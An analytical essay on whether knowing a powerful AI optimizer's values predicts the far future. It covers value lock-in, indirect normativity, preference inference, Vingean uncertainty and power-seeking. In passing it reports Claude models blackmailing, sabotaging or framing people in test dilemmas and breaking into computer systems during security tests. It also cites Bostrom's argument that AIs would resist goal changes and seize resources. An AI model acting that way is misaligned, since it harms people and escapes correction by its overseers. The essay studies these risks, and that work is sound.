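# Knowing a powerful optimizer's values versus predicting the world it would produce

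## The question and the concepts it needs

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who study the long-run future, meaning the next million years and beyond, have given much attention to scenarios in which a very capable AI, or an institution that AI systems run, gains lasting control of civilization and its values never change after that. One might infer that if we know those values, we know how the long-run future will go, because it will go the way they favor. To estimate how good the future will be, we would then need little more than a list of the values that might end up in control, with a probability and a worth for each.

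Published versions of the inference are more guarded than that. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if designers can engineer an AI to stably pursue a goal they chose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and so we might know "something about its behavior" before it exists. He calls this "predictability through design competence". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill write in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the value of a world under a ruling superintelligence would depend "in considerable part" on the ruler's goals. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes a little further. It says that an immortal dictator's society could turn out in many ways "depending primarily" on the dictator's preferences. That is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's,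 but still far weaker than saying the outcome would depend entirely on those preferences.

### Optimizers, values and lock-in

An optimizer is a system that picks the option that ranks highest by its values among those it can find. It need not resemble a person. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) preferred the term "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with honesty and modesty, and a machine can be extremely good at reaching its goals without either. On their account, such a machine need not be sentient.

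Here, an optimizer's values are whatever determines how it ranks possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might go, from beginning to end. When numbers can express the ranking, the values take the form of a utility function, U, which assigns each world a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked worlds.

The standard definition of value lock-in comes from *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which Forethought published in a fuller edition in 2023. Before the lock-in event, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values; afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Under this definition, a lock-in that eventually ends still counts if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev,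 Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also uses the term for a nearer-term risk, that AI systems trained on today's norms fail to adapt as those norms change.

Under an older definition, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a future is locked in when its key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues don't use this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. An AI built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so.

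Their definition of value lock-in is a special case of a broader one, which covers the lock-in of any important feature of the future. One feature can be locked in while others stay open. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the rise of the United States or China to world dominance might count too, even if the winner's system of government then changed dramatically over the centuries. Value lock-in fixes what the powerful favor. How many minds there will be, what they will be made of and how they will spend their time are further features, which may or may not follow from those values.

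The probabilities in the definition are also those of an imagined observer. Finnveden and colleagues describe someone far better informed than we are, who has watched millions of civilizations like ours run their course. They call a feature stable if this observer would expect it to last. A future could therefore be nearly certain to the observer even if we find it hard to predict.

### The case that lock-in is feasible

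Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not involve superintelligence. They ask what well-resourced actors who wanted stability could do with such systems, and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to do it.

They begin with storage. Computers hold information as discrete digits, so an institution can keep many copies of its values, compare them and correct any copy that differs from the majority. The chance that random damage alters a majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. A similar method protects computation by repeating each step on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. Holding the error rate constant over w operations requires a total number of operations proportional to w log w, which is manageable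 even when w is huge. Error correction can't help if a meteor destroys the whole computer, but copies in other places can. The remaining threats are worldwide catastrophe and deliberate attack. An institution could also preserve whole minds, rather than just a text, and ask them how its values apply to a new case.

An intact record matters only if someone acts on it faithfully. The AI systems would have to pursue the intended goals and keep pursuing them as they learned. The first requirement is the alignment problem, which nobody had solved when Finnveden and colleagues wrote. They argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level systems would be enough, a dominant institution could ban unaligned rivals and so use slow and expensive methods, and values close to the founders' own might be close enough. To limit later drift, they propose regularly resetting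 systems to a tested state, having copies that have learned less supervise experienced systems, and taking majority votes among copies that received different briefings. An institution that feared drift most could stop philosophical inquiry altogether, or stop technological progress.

For outside threats, the argument supposes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the sky with dust, and machines with nuclear or stored power could keep running through that. Loyal AI systems would be numerous enough to watch each human opponent individually. Finnveden and colleagues make exceptions for alien civilizations, the eventual end of usable resources and some physical event on the scale of the universe.

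They say that storage and protection from disruption "seem solid", but that faithful execution is "somewhat less certain" because they know of no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about feasibility over millions of years on Earth, since a civilization could manage that by stagnating completely. Setting aliens aside, they think feasibility over trillions of years is more likely than not, and they treat 20% as a fairly robust minimum for its probability.

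The stagnant civilization, whose stability they are most confident about, is also the easiest to foresee. Both their argument and any forecast are less secure for a civilization that keeps learning and spreads through space.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), call the report the best extended discussion of lock-in. Others doubt the report's conclusion; the economist Robin Hanson discussed an earlier statement of it in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. The inference from values to the future sets that dispute aside and assumes lock-in is already in place.

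### Two examples

The first example is a happiness maximizer, an AI that ranks worlds by the total happiness in them. Bostrom (2014) describes a utility function of this kind in *Superintelligence*, in discussing a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. In an online question session, *Science AMA series*, he suggested that such an AI would like to tile the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible, perhaps in the form of digital minds in permanent euphoria. A naive forecaster, taking "happiness" in its everyday sense, would instead predict a much improved version of the present world, with enormous numbers of healthy people enjoying their lives, eventually around many stars.

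The second, a constitution enforcer, adapts a case of MacAskill's. He imagines a hegemon, a single dominant power or coalition, that wants to lock in a constitution, possibly a very complex one. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives that AGI authority over the police and the army, or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have kept their goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Now suppose the hegemon has no further say, leaving an AI that ranks worlds by how fully everyone in them complies with a fixed text. The naive forecast is that the society the drafters had in mind would continue indefinitely,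 with the same offices, elections on schedule, the same rights, and daily life not so different from the drafters' own.

The maximizer's values leave less undecided than the enforcer's. The maximizer always prefers more happiness, so it has a reason to care about almost everything. The enforcer may be indifferent among a vast number of worlds that satisfy its bill of rights, which could include both a planet of monasteries and a planet of casinos.

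### A simple model and three gaps

A simple model shows where such forecasts can fail. It joins Bostrom's picture of a utility-maximizing agent to the ordinary mathematics of choice under constraints; the combination, and the use of it to sort a forecaster's ignorance, is a synthesis of ideas that the literature mostly treats apart. Let F be the feasible set: all the worlds the optimizer could bring about, given physics, its resources and the other agents it has to deal with. The optimizer brings about w\*, the world in F with the highest U:

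w\* = argmax U(w), for w in F

"Argmax" means the item that scores highest, not the score itself. If several worlds tie for the highest score, as they may for the constitution enforcer, the model only narrows w\* to that group. The model is also idealized, since a real optimizer chooses among the options it finds and can make mistakes.

A forecaster who knows U may still not know F. Suppose the forecaster can think of two feasible worlds, one with U = 10 and one with U = 12, and predicts the second. The optimizer finds a third world, with U = 5,000, that the forecaster never imagined. The prediction is wrong even though the forecaster knew U exactly. The forecaster could still have correctly predicted that a competent optimizer would produce a world scoring at least 12.

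A separate difficulty is translating values into physical terms. People state values in words such as "happiness" or "free speech", and something has to determine which physical arrangements those words refer to. Bostrom observes that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition must end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Examples from Muehlhauser and Helm show that two AIs with the same resources and the same word in their instructions could produce very different worlds, depending on how the word is defined. Some neuroscientists hold that pleasure is a "gloss" that particular brain regions add to sensations. An AI that maximized human pleasure in this sense might alter our brains to apply the most gloss to one convenient experience, such as lying still on the ground. If "pleasure" instead covered any reward signal, including a digital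 one, the AI could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it could hold.

Finally, suppose the forecaster has settled both matters and knows that w\* is the universe of tiny, blissful minds. Whether that future is good depends on the forecaster's own moral view, which we can write as a second function, V. A convinced hedonistic utilitarian might think this future close to the best possible. Muehlhauser and Helm take the dismay most people feel at such worlds as a sign that pleasure is not the only thing we value. U and F don't settle this disagreement, so the forecaster can know every fact about w\* and still be uncertain of its worth, V(w\*).

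This last gap closes if V and U are the same function. The forecaster can then be sure that w\* is the best feasible world without knowing what it looks like. Someone who cares about how people live, as well as whether they obey the law, can't be sure of this with the constitution enforcer, because the constitution may leave open much of what makes a life worthwhile.

### Two starting positions

One position holds that values are the best possible guide to the far future. In the past they were a poor guide, because rulers died and their successors wanted other things, new technology upset old arrangements, and foreigners invaded. MacAskill argues that AGI and what follows from it could end most of this. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Civilization might also reach technological maturity, the point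 at which it has made all the major discoveries. Two rulers with equal resources would then have much the same F, and any large difference between their futures would have to come from U. (That last step is an inference from MacAskill's premises; he does not put it in these terms.) Greater intelligence also makes values a better guide, since by Bostrom's reasoning a more intelligent agent is more resourceful in pursuing its goal.

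The opposing position is that a ruler's values do not fully determine the future, and that its power makes this worse, because an optimizer strong enough to get its way can also use means that nobody has thought of. Muehlhauser and Helm write that "we can't predict exactly" what a pleasure-maximizing machine would do, and that rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation, which is the constitution enforcer's problem. The values may also be unfinished. MacAskill counts among lasting values those that include a procedure for their own revision, and a person can know the procedure without knowing what values it will produce. Even Finnveden and colleagues concede that most goals refer to other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals if the meaning of those concepts shifts.

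A person could accept both claims, because the first is comparative and the second is absolute. We could learn more about the far future from the ruler's values than from anything else, and still learn rather little. The conflict becomes sharper when someone estimates numerically how good the future would be under a given set of values. MacAskill requires only that a lasting change predictably affect the future's expected value, not that we foresee what the world will contain. We can estimate that value without picturing w\*, but we need some grounds for a view about V(w\*), and knowing U provides them directly only where U and V agree.

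## What it means to know an optimizer's values

People who claim to know what an AI values may have a document, such as a constitution, a formula that scores possible worlds, or only a procedure for arriving at values, such as "do what these people would want after full reflection". They rarely mean that they could write down the AI's utility function. A forecaster can do different things with a document, a formula and a procedure.

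To see the differences, suppose that a thousand years after lock-in, doctors can cheaply and permanently alter people's brains so that they are always content and have no interest in politics. The AI in charge could forbid the treatment, permit it or impose it on everyone.

### Documents and formulas

A constitution that guarantees free elections and free speech doesn't settle whether the treatment is allowed. The treatment takes away nobody's right to vote, but nobody will vote if everyone gets the treatment. The constitution does settle the cases its drafters had in mind, such as a general cancelling an election, and very similar ones. It gives no clear answer where a key word is vague or two clauses conflict, as when someone claims a free-speech right to publish instructions for making a plague.

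Some documents, even clear ones, determine very little about the future. Forethought lists a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as one goal that an institution could preserve. Someone who knew that an AI would enforce this ban forever, and knew nothing else about its values, could predict the absence of those weapons but almost nothing else about the future.

The constitution enforcer has a document and was trained by its creators to understand it. Forethought expects that preserved AI minds could give "(mostly) unambiguous judgments of novel situations". The outcome of a hard case then depends on both the text and the interpreter's dispositions, so a forecaster who has read the text but can't question the interpreter knows only part of the AI's values. The forecaster doesn't know, for example, what the AI does when it has no clear answer. Forethought suggests that a cautious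 institution might pick a sub-optimal but non-catastrophic resolution and keep its systems away from whatever raised the doubt. Such an institution might ban the brain treatment simply because it couldn't classify the treatment.

If U is total happiness, the formula settles the case, given the facts. The AI imposes the treatment on everyone if that adds more happiness than any other use of the same resources. People's objections count only as far as they affect the total. A formula also settles trade-offs that a sentence like "Make people happy" leaves open, such as whether to prefer ten billion people at happiness level 8 or a hundred billion at level 1. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so an AI that maximizes the total prefers the larger population, while one that maximizes the average prefers the smaller.

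When outcomes are uncertain, predicting an AI's choices requires knowing the utilities it assigns to possible worlds, not just its ranking of them. Suppose an AI maximizes expected utility and ranks world A above B, and B above C. If their utilities are 100, 60 and 0, the AI prefers a guarantee of B to an even chance of A or C, which has an expected utility of 50. If B's utility is only 40, the AI takes the gamble. The ranking is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the ranking couldn't predict the choice.

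Even a complete formula refers to things in the world, and what its terms refer to may change as the AI's model of the world changes. The formula may also be a proxy, a simpler measure used in place of what its designers meant. There may also be no formula to know. Forethought thinks an AI's goals might sit in a separate component, such as an explicit utility function, but notes that humans seem to store their values as a scattered mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI stores its values as we do, any formula we write for it only summarizes its tendencies and may fail in cases we didn't consider.

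### Procedures with unknown results

A short program can specify the digit of pi at decimal position 10^100, and a mathematician can verify that the program is correct, but nobody knows the digit. Similarly, people can know how an optimizer's values are defined without knowing what those values favor. The best-known example is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

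Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, and we need only one extra fact to predict that volition. Yudkowsky then supposes Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how he would want someone to program one. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He would probably write a different AI depending on how those years went.

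Yudkowsky uses three terms, which he calls ad hoc, for what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. "Spread" is unpredictability, which arises when what Fred would want depends on chance, unknown facts or calculations too long to carry out. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, who couldn't understand it if the distance were long. Humanity's reflective verdict on the brain treatment could suffer from all three. It might depend on which arguments people happened to hear first, or rest on considerations that nobody alive today would understand.

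A forecaster could predict what Yudkowsky's proposed AI would prevent with more confidence than what it would bring about, because he wants it to require less agreement for preventing something than for steering people into a specific future. He also thinks distant and unpredictable wishes should count for more as objections than as instructions. He imagines an 80% probability that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not filling everyone's life with them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI of this kind would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, though a programmer may not be available after lock-in.

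Yudkowsky also allows the extrapolated volition to rewrite or replace the procedure that computes it. In another post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the result as new code that overwrites the current AI. Someone who knew the original procedure perfectly would know where the process starts, but not necessarily which values eventually govern.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's topic page *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Bostrom also discusses telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. The strategy appeals to designers who don't trust their own moral views, but they would have little need for it if they could foresee the result.

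Bostrom also distinguishes two ways to build such an AI. The first AI carries out the procedure and then pursues the goals it produces. The second has the goal, from the start, of satisfying whatever the procedure would produce, and runs the procedure only to find out what that is. The second AI's U is already settled, though neither the AI nor anyone else knows what it is. Someone whose own standard is humanity's reflective choice could still rate this AI's future highly.

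### Inferring values from conduct

Without a document, formula or procedure that specifies an AI's values, people have to infer them from what it does. Expected utility is a precedent for this. Yudkowsky recalled in a mailing-list post that it began as a way to summarize decisions that obeyed certain consistency axioms, so that "wanting is deduced from deciding". An agent that makes mistakes may break those axioms, and an observer then has to work out both what it wants and how it errs.

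Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation alone can't separate the two. They had in mind an AI that studies a human, but the same mathematics applies when humans study an AI. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its choice in every situation. Let R be its reward function, which scores each choice, and let p be its planner, the method by which it turns R into a policy. Then

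p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π completely, so watching for longer can't help. For any reward function R, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore R and produce π regardless.

Suppose a medical AI must choose between giving a patient medicine or poison, and it always gives medicine. At least three accounts fit this behavior. The last column goes beyond the theorem by showing what the AI would choose if it kept the same values but became a perfect planner.

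| Score for medicine | Score for poison | How the AI chooses | Choice now | Choice as a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Highest score | Medicine | Medicine |
| −1 | 1 | Lowest score | Medicine | Poison |
| 0 | 0 | Medicine, whatever the scores | Medicine | Either |

Any of these accounts would let someone predict tomorrow's choice correctly. The predictions would differ only once the AI became much better at getting what it wanted, which is the situation a forecaster of lock-in cares about.

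Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity gives no reason to prefer the sensible account over the lower two rows, which most people would dismiss as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both takes very little extra code, so the AI that wants to poison patients and always fails is about as simple as the one that wants to cure them. The planner that ignores its rewards can be simpler than a realistic account, because a programmer could build it from π alone. A realistic account of a human would also need detailed facts about bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally for this last step and call it a conjecture. Their results also assume a "reasonable"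 programming language, since a perverse one could make any account the shortest.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational that they didn't learn from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. For a powerful optimizer, observers can already assume that it is competent. If the AI reliably picks whatever scores highest, its actions aren't failed attempts to achieve something else.

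Even when an AI is competent, its behavior can fit more than one account of its values. An AI that gives patients medicine might value their health, or it might value handing over medicine. To tell which, we would have to watch it where handing over medicine does the patient no good. According to earlier work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, observers can resolve this more ordinary ambiguity if they see a fully rational agent act in environments that cover every possible way for actions to lead to results. No real test comes close to covering that range. Good conduct is also compatible with very strange motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

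The theorem concerns only behavior, but an AI's developers can also examine its internal mechanisms. How much they can learn that way remains uncertain. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to why they act as they do.

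### Measured and trained values in current models

A model's answers about its values are an unreliable guide to its actions. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) posed identical value conflicts to four models, both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out as an agent with software tools. The same model showed markedly different priorities in the two formats. The paper also includes a theorem, but it shows little more than that the priorities match completely only when both formats produce the same distribution of results.

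The benchmark contains 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments and draws on 28 psychological inventories that together distinguish 332 values. Each task puts two values in conflict without mentioning either, so the conflict emerges only as the AI works. For every task, Dong and colleagues prepared two model runs, one favoring each value, and psychologists checked them. Another language model scored the tested AI's run for both values against a list of observable behaviors. The researchers tested 14 models with four "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, and collected more than 60,000 runs.

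The models had similar values. On an inventory of moral foundations, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14 models, and authority or purity came last for 10. On an inventory of everyday values, privacy was in the bottom two for every model. But changing the harness, the software around the model, shifted a model's profile, and adding skills (packaged instructions) shifted it more. A forecaster who knew only the model would therefore have an incomplete picture of the agent's values.

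Some of the gap between a model's multiple-choice answers and its behavior in practical tasks may come from differences in how the two tests measure values. A model might also have the same values in both settings but be worse at pursuing them in one. The gap therefore doesn't show that each model has two sets of values. A profile based on conduct can't distinguish different values from worse pursuit of the same values, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

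Developers know more than an outside observer does, since they chose the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far training of this kind carries over to new situations in Anthropic's Claude models. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of examples, so the model learned something from the explanations that it hadn't learned from the choices alone.

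A model could do well on such dilemmas and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas of this sort, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on less similar material, conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations matched the improvement from their largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

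They also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the material wasn't aimed at blackmail. The improvement from training on the constitution lasted through further training. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A model can evidently learn a description of its intended values without fully treating the description as its own.

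Results from elsewhere are mixed. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improves behavior well beyond the training scenarios. They succeeded with one openly available model but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributed this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Together these results suggest that developers can influence how a model behaves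 in unfamiliar situations, but can't yet predict that behavior from the values they tried to teach.

### From current models to a lasting optimizer

The lock-in scenario assumes an optimizer with stable values, and nobody has shown that current models have them. If a chatbot's priorities change when someone gives it tools, that is only weak evidence that a carefully engineered successor's would change as easily. Forethought points out that future designers might build AIs that pursue one goal more single-mindedly than any human does, test them in simulated high-stakes situations, and perhaps read their thoughts directly.

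Developers would probably judge a powerful optimizer's values from the same kinds of evidence they use today, including tests, training records and the AI's own explanations, all gathered before it had control. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls contexts in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". An AI in control would meet such contexts all the time. Its developers could simulate them, but couldn't safely test the AI in real ones.

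Testing an AI can't rule out failures once it has power. If an AI passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations. This holds only for situations drawn from the same pool as the tests, and an AI that governs for a million years would face far more than 1,000 decisions. Kutasov and colleagues likewise warn that a score of 0% on their dilemmas doesn't guarantee safety in all possible situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These judgments are consistent, because good behavior from today's models is limited evidence about what a much more capable system would do with power.

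Anyone who hears that "we know what this AI values" could ask:

- Is the knowledge a document, a formula or a procedure? If it is a procedure, has anyone seen the result, and can the procedure change itself?
- Who or what interprets the values in cases they don't clearly cover, and what happens when the interpreter has no answer?
- Do we know how the AI trades one good against another and how it treats risk, or only which things it favors?
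- If the evidence is conduct, what else could explain it, and what would each explanation predict if the AI became much better at planning?
- Did the tests cover settings unlike the training, including practical tasks and different harnesses?
- Is the AI that will hold power the same system that people tested, running with the same software around it?

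## What values and competence alone let us predict

Suppose a forecaster has good answers to all of these questions and knows exactly what an optimizer values, and suppose the optimizer is very good at getting it. The forecaster can then predict some things about the future with confidence, even without knowing the optimizer's plans, its technology or the obstacles it will meet.

### Predicting a result without the steps

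In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the streets, so he can't tell which way the car will go at each intersection, yet he can predict that they will reach the airport. He could have predicted this before getting into the car, and just as confidently if the friend had lived in another part of the city. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

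Astronomers predict where a planet will be by measuring where it is now and running a model forward, and small initial errors tend to grow with each step. Predicting that a driver will reach the airport doesn't require knowing where the driver starts. The prediction is about as reliable for a route with forty turns as for one with four, because a driver who meets a closed road finds another way. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared the driver to a thermostat. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

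The case for forecasting from values is that an optimizer in lasting control would keep steering toward the outcome it wanted, much as a driver corrects course to reach a destination. If an accident or an invention threatened that outcome, the optimizer would notice and respond, and no serious rival could stop it. Over a million years it would face more surprises, but it would also have more time to recover from them.

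### Vinge's principle

Deep Blue, a chess program built at IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted, so a weaker player can't predict all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, states the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who recalled that when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

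The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where people can already play perfectly. It also assumes that forecasters rely on their own minds and have limited time. One reader of the article objected that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though it would take far too long to be practical.

Deep Blue's programmers could no longer predict its moves once they had made it better at chess than they were, but they still knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about a smarter agent's actions and confidence about their result. Both increase as the agent gets smarter.

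### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows that confidence about the result need not come from beliefs about the individual moves. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and on each of its turns you assign a probability to every legal move. You can be well calibrated even if you know very little, for example by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% probability. Now imagine another player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you have the same beliefs about what the two players will do next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

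A simplified game with ten critical positions shows how this is possible. In each position, your opponent has two plausible moves, one sound and one disastrous. You can't tell which is which, so you give each a probability of 50%, whether your opponent is Deep Blue or RandomBlue. Deep Blue looks far enough ahead to find the sound move every time, but RandomBlue finds it only half the time, so its chance of getting through all ten positions is 1 in 1,024.

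For each opponent, the probability of winning is a sum over its possible moves m:

P(win) = Σ P(m) × P(win | m)

Deep Blue and RandomBlue have the same P(m), the probability that the opponent chooses move m, but different P(win | m), the probability that the opponent wins given that it chose m. Deep Blue chooses a move because it has calculated that the move is better than every alternative, so its choice is evidence that the move is good. RandomBlue's choice is not, because it picks its moves by lottery.

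RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. The difference between the two players is clearest when a move surprises you. Suppose you gave a queen sacrifice a 1% chance. If Deep Blue plays it, you should suspect that it found something you missed, and expect to do worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays it, you should expect to win sooner. The players differ because you can't calculate as well as Deep Blue. If you could, you would put all your probability on the move it was about to make, and RandomBlue would play the same game.

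Listing a happiness maximizer's possible policies, giving each a probability and averaging their apparent effects would predict RandomBlue's future rather than the maximizer's. If the AI demolished every hospital, a forecaster should suspect that this somehow increases total happiness, however wasteful it looks. That inference requires confidence in both the AI's competence and its values. A forecaster less sure of its values should also consider that the AI may never have been maximizing happiness.

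### A class of outcomes and its members

Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better at chess than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief is a prediction that the final position will belong to the class in which Kasparov has won. He concedes that such classes are "extremely vague", because each contains a vast number of positions, but a draw or a loss for Kasparov would still prove the prediction wrong.

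The vagueness doesn't matter to someone who cares only about who wins. But suppose a spectator has bet that one of White's knights will still be on the board at the end. Knowing that White is the far stronger player doesn't help much, because White might keep the knight to protect the king or give it up for a quicker checkmate. It helps a little, since strong players don't lose pieces carelessly, but White protects the knight only as far as that helps to win.

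The same limit applies to forecasts from a utility function. Let c be a score that the forecaster knows the optimizer can reach, and let C be the class of feasible worlds that score at least c. If the optimizer is competent, then

P(w is in C) ≈ 1

A more capable optimizer can reach worlds with higher U, so probability concentrates on those worlds. But we can't tell from competence alone which of them will occur, or even how likely each one is.

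A forecaster may be unable to predict which world the optimizer would produce because several worlds tie for the highest score on U, as all checkmates do for a chess program whose only goal is to win. Studying U more closely won't help in that case. Alternatively, a single world may score highest, but the forecaster can't work out which one, perhaps because they can't even list the options. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls this inability to list the options cognitive uncontainability.

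How much this matters depends on V, the forecaster's own measure of how good a world is. Suppose C contains three worlds, which the forecaster values at 90, 50 and 5. A forecaster who knows only that one of the three will occur can predict very little about how good the outcome will be. If the values were 90, 88 and 85, knowing C would be nearly as useful as knowing which world will occur. The forecaster therefore needs to know how much V varies within C, and whether the optimizer's search favors worlds with low V, as strong optimization sometimes does.

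### Means that serve most goals

Some predictions don't require knowing the optimizer's goals. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. If we found superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives and if it stops others from changing that goal, since it would probably stop pursuing the old goal after the change. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with most projects. In Bostrom's example, even an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and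 eliminate potential threats. If the thesis is right, we could predict, without knowing anything about U, that an agent would protect itself, acquire resources and expand.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal version of part of this argument. They modeled an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function R gives the reward for every state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The agent always makes the moves that earn the most discounted reward. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well such an agent can do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

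POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [B(s, γ) − R(s)]

B(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

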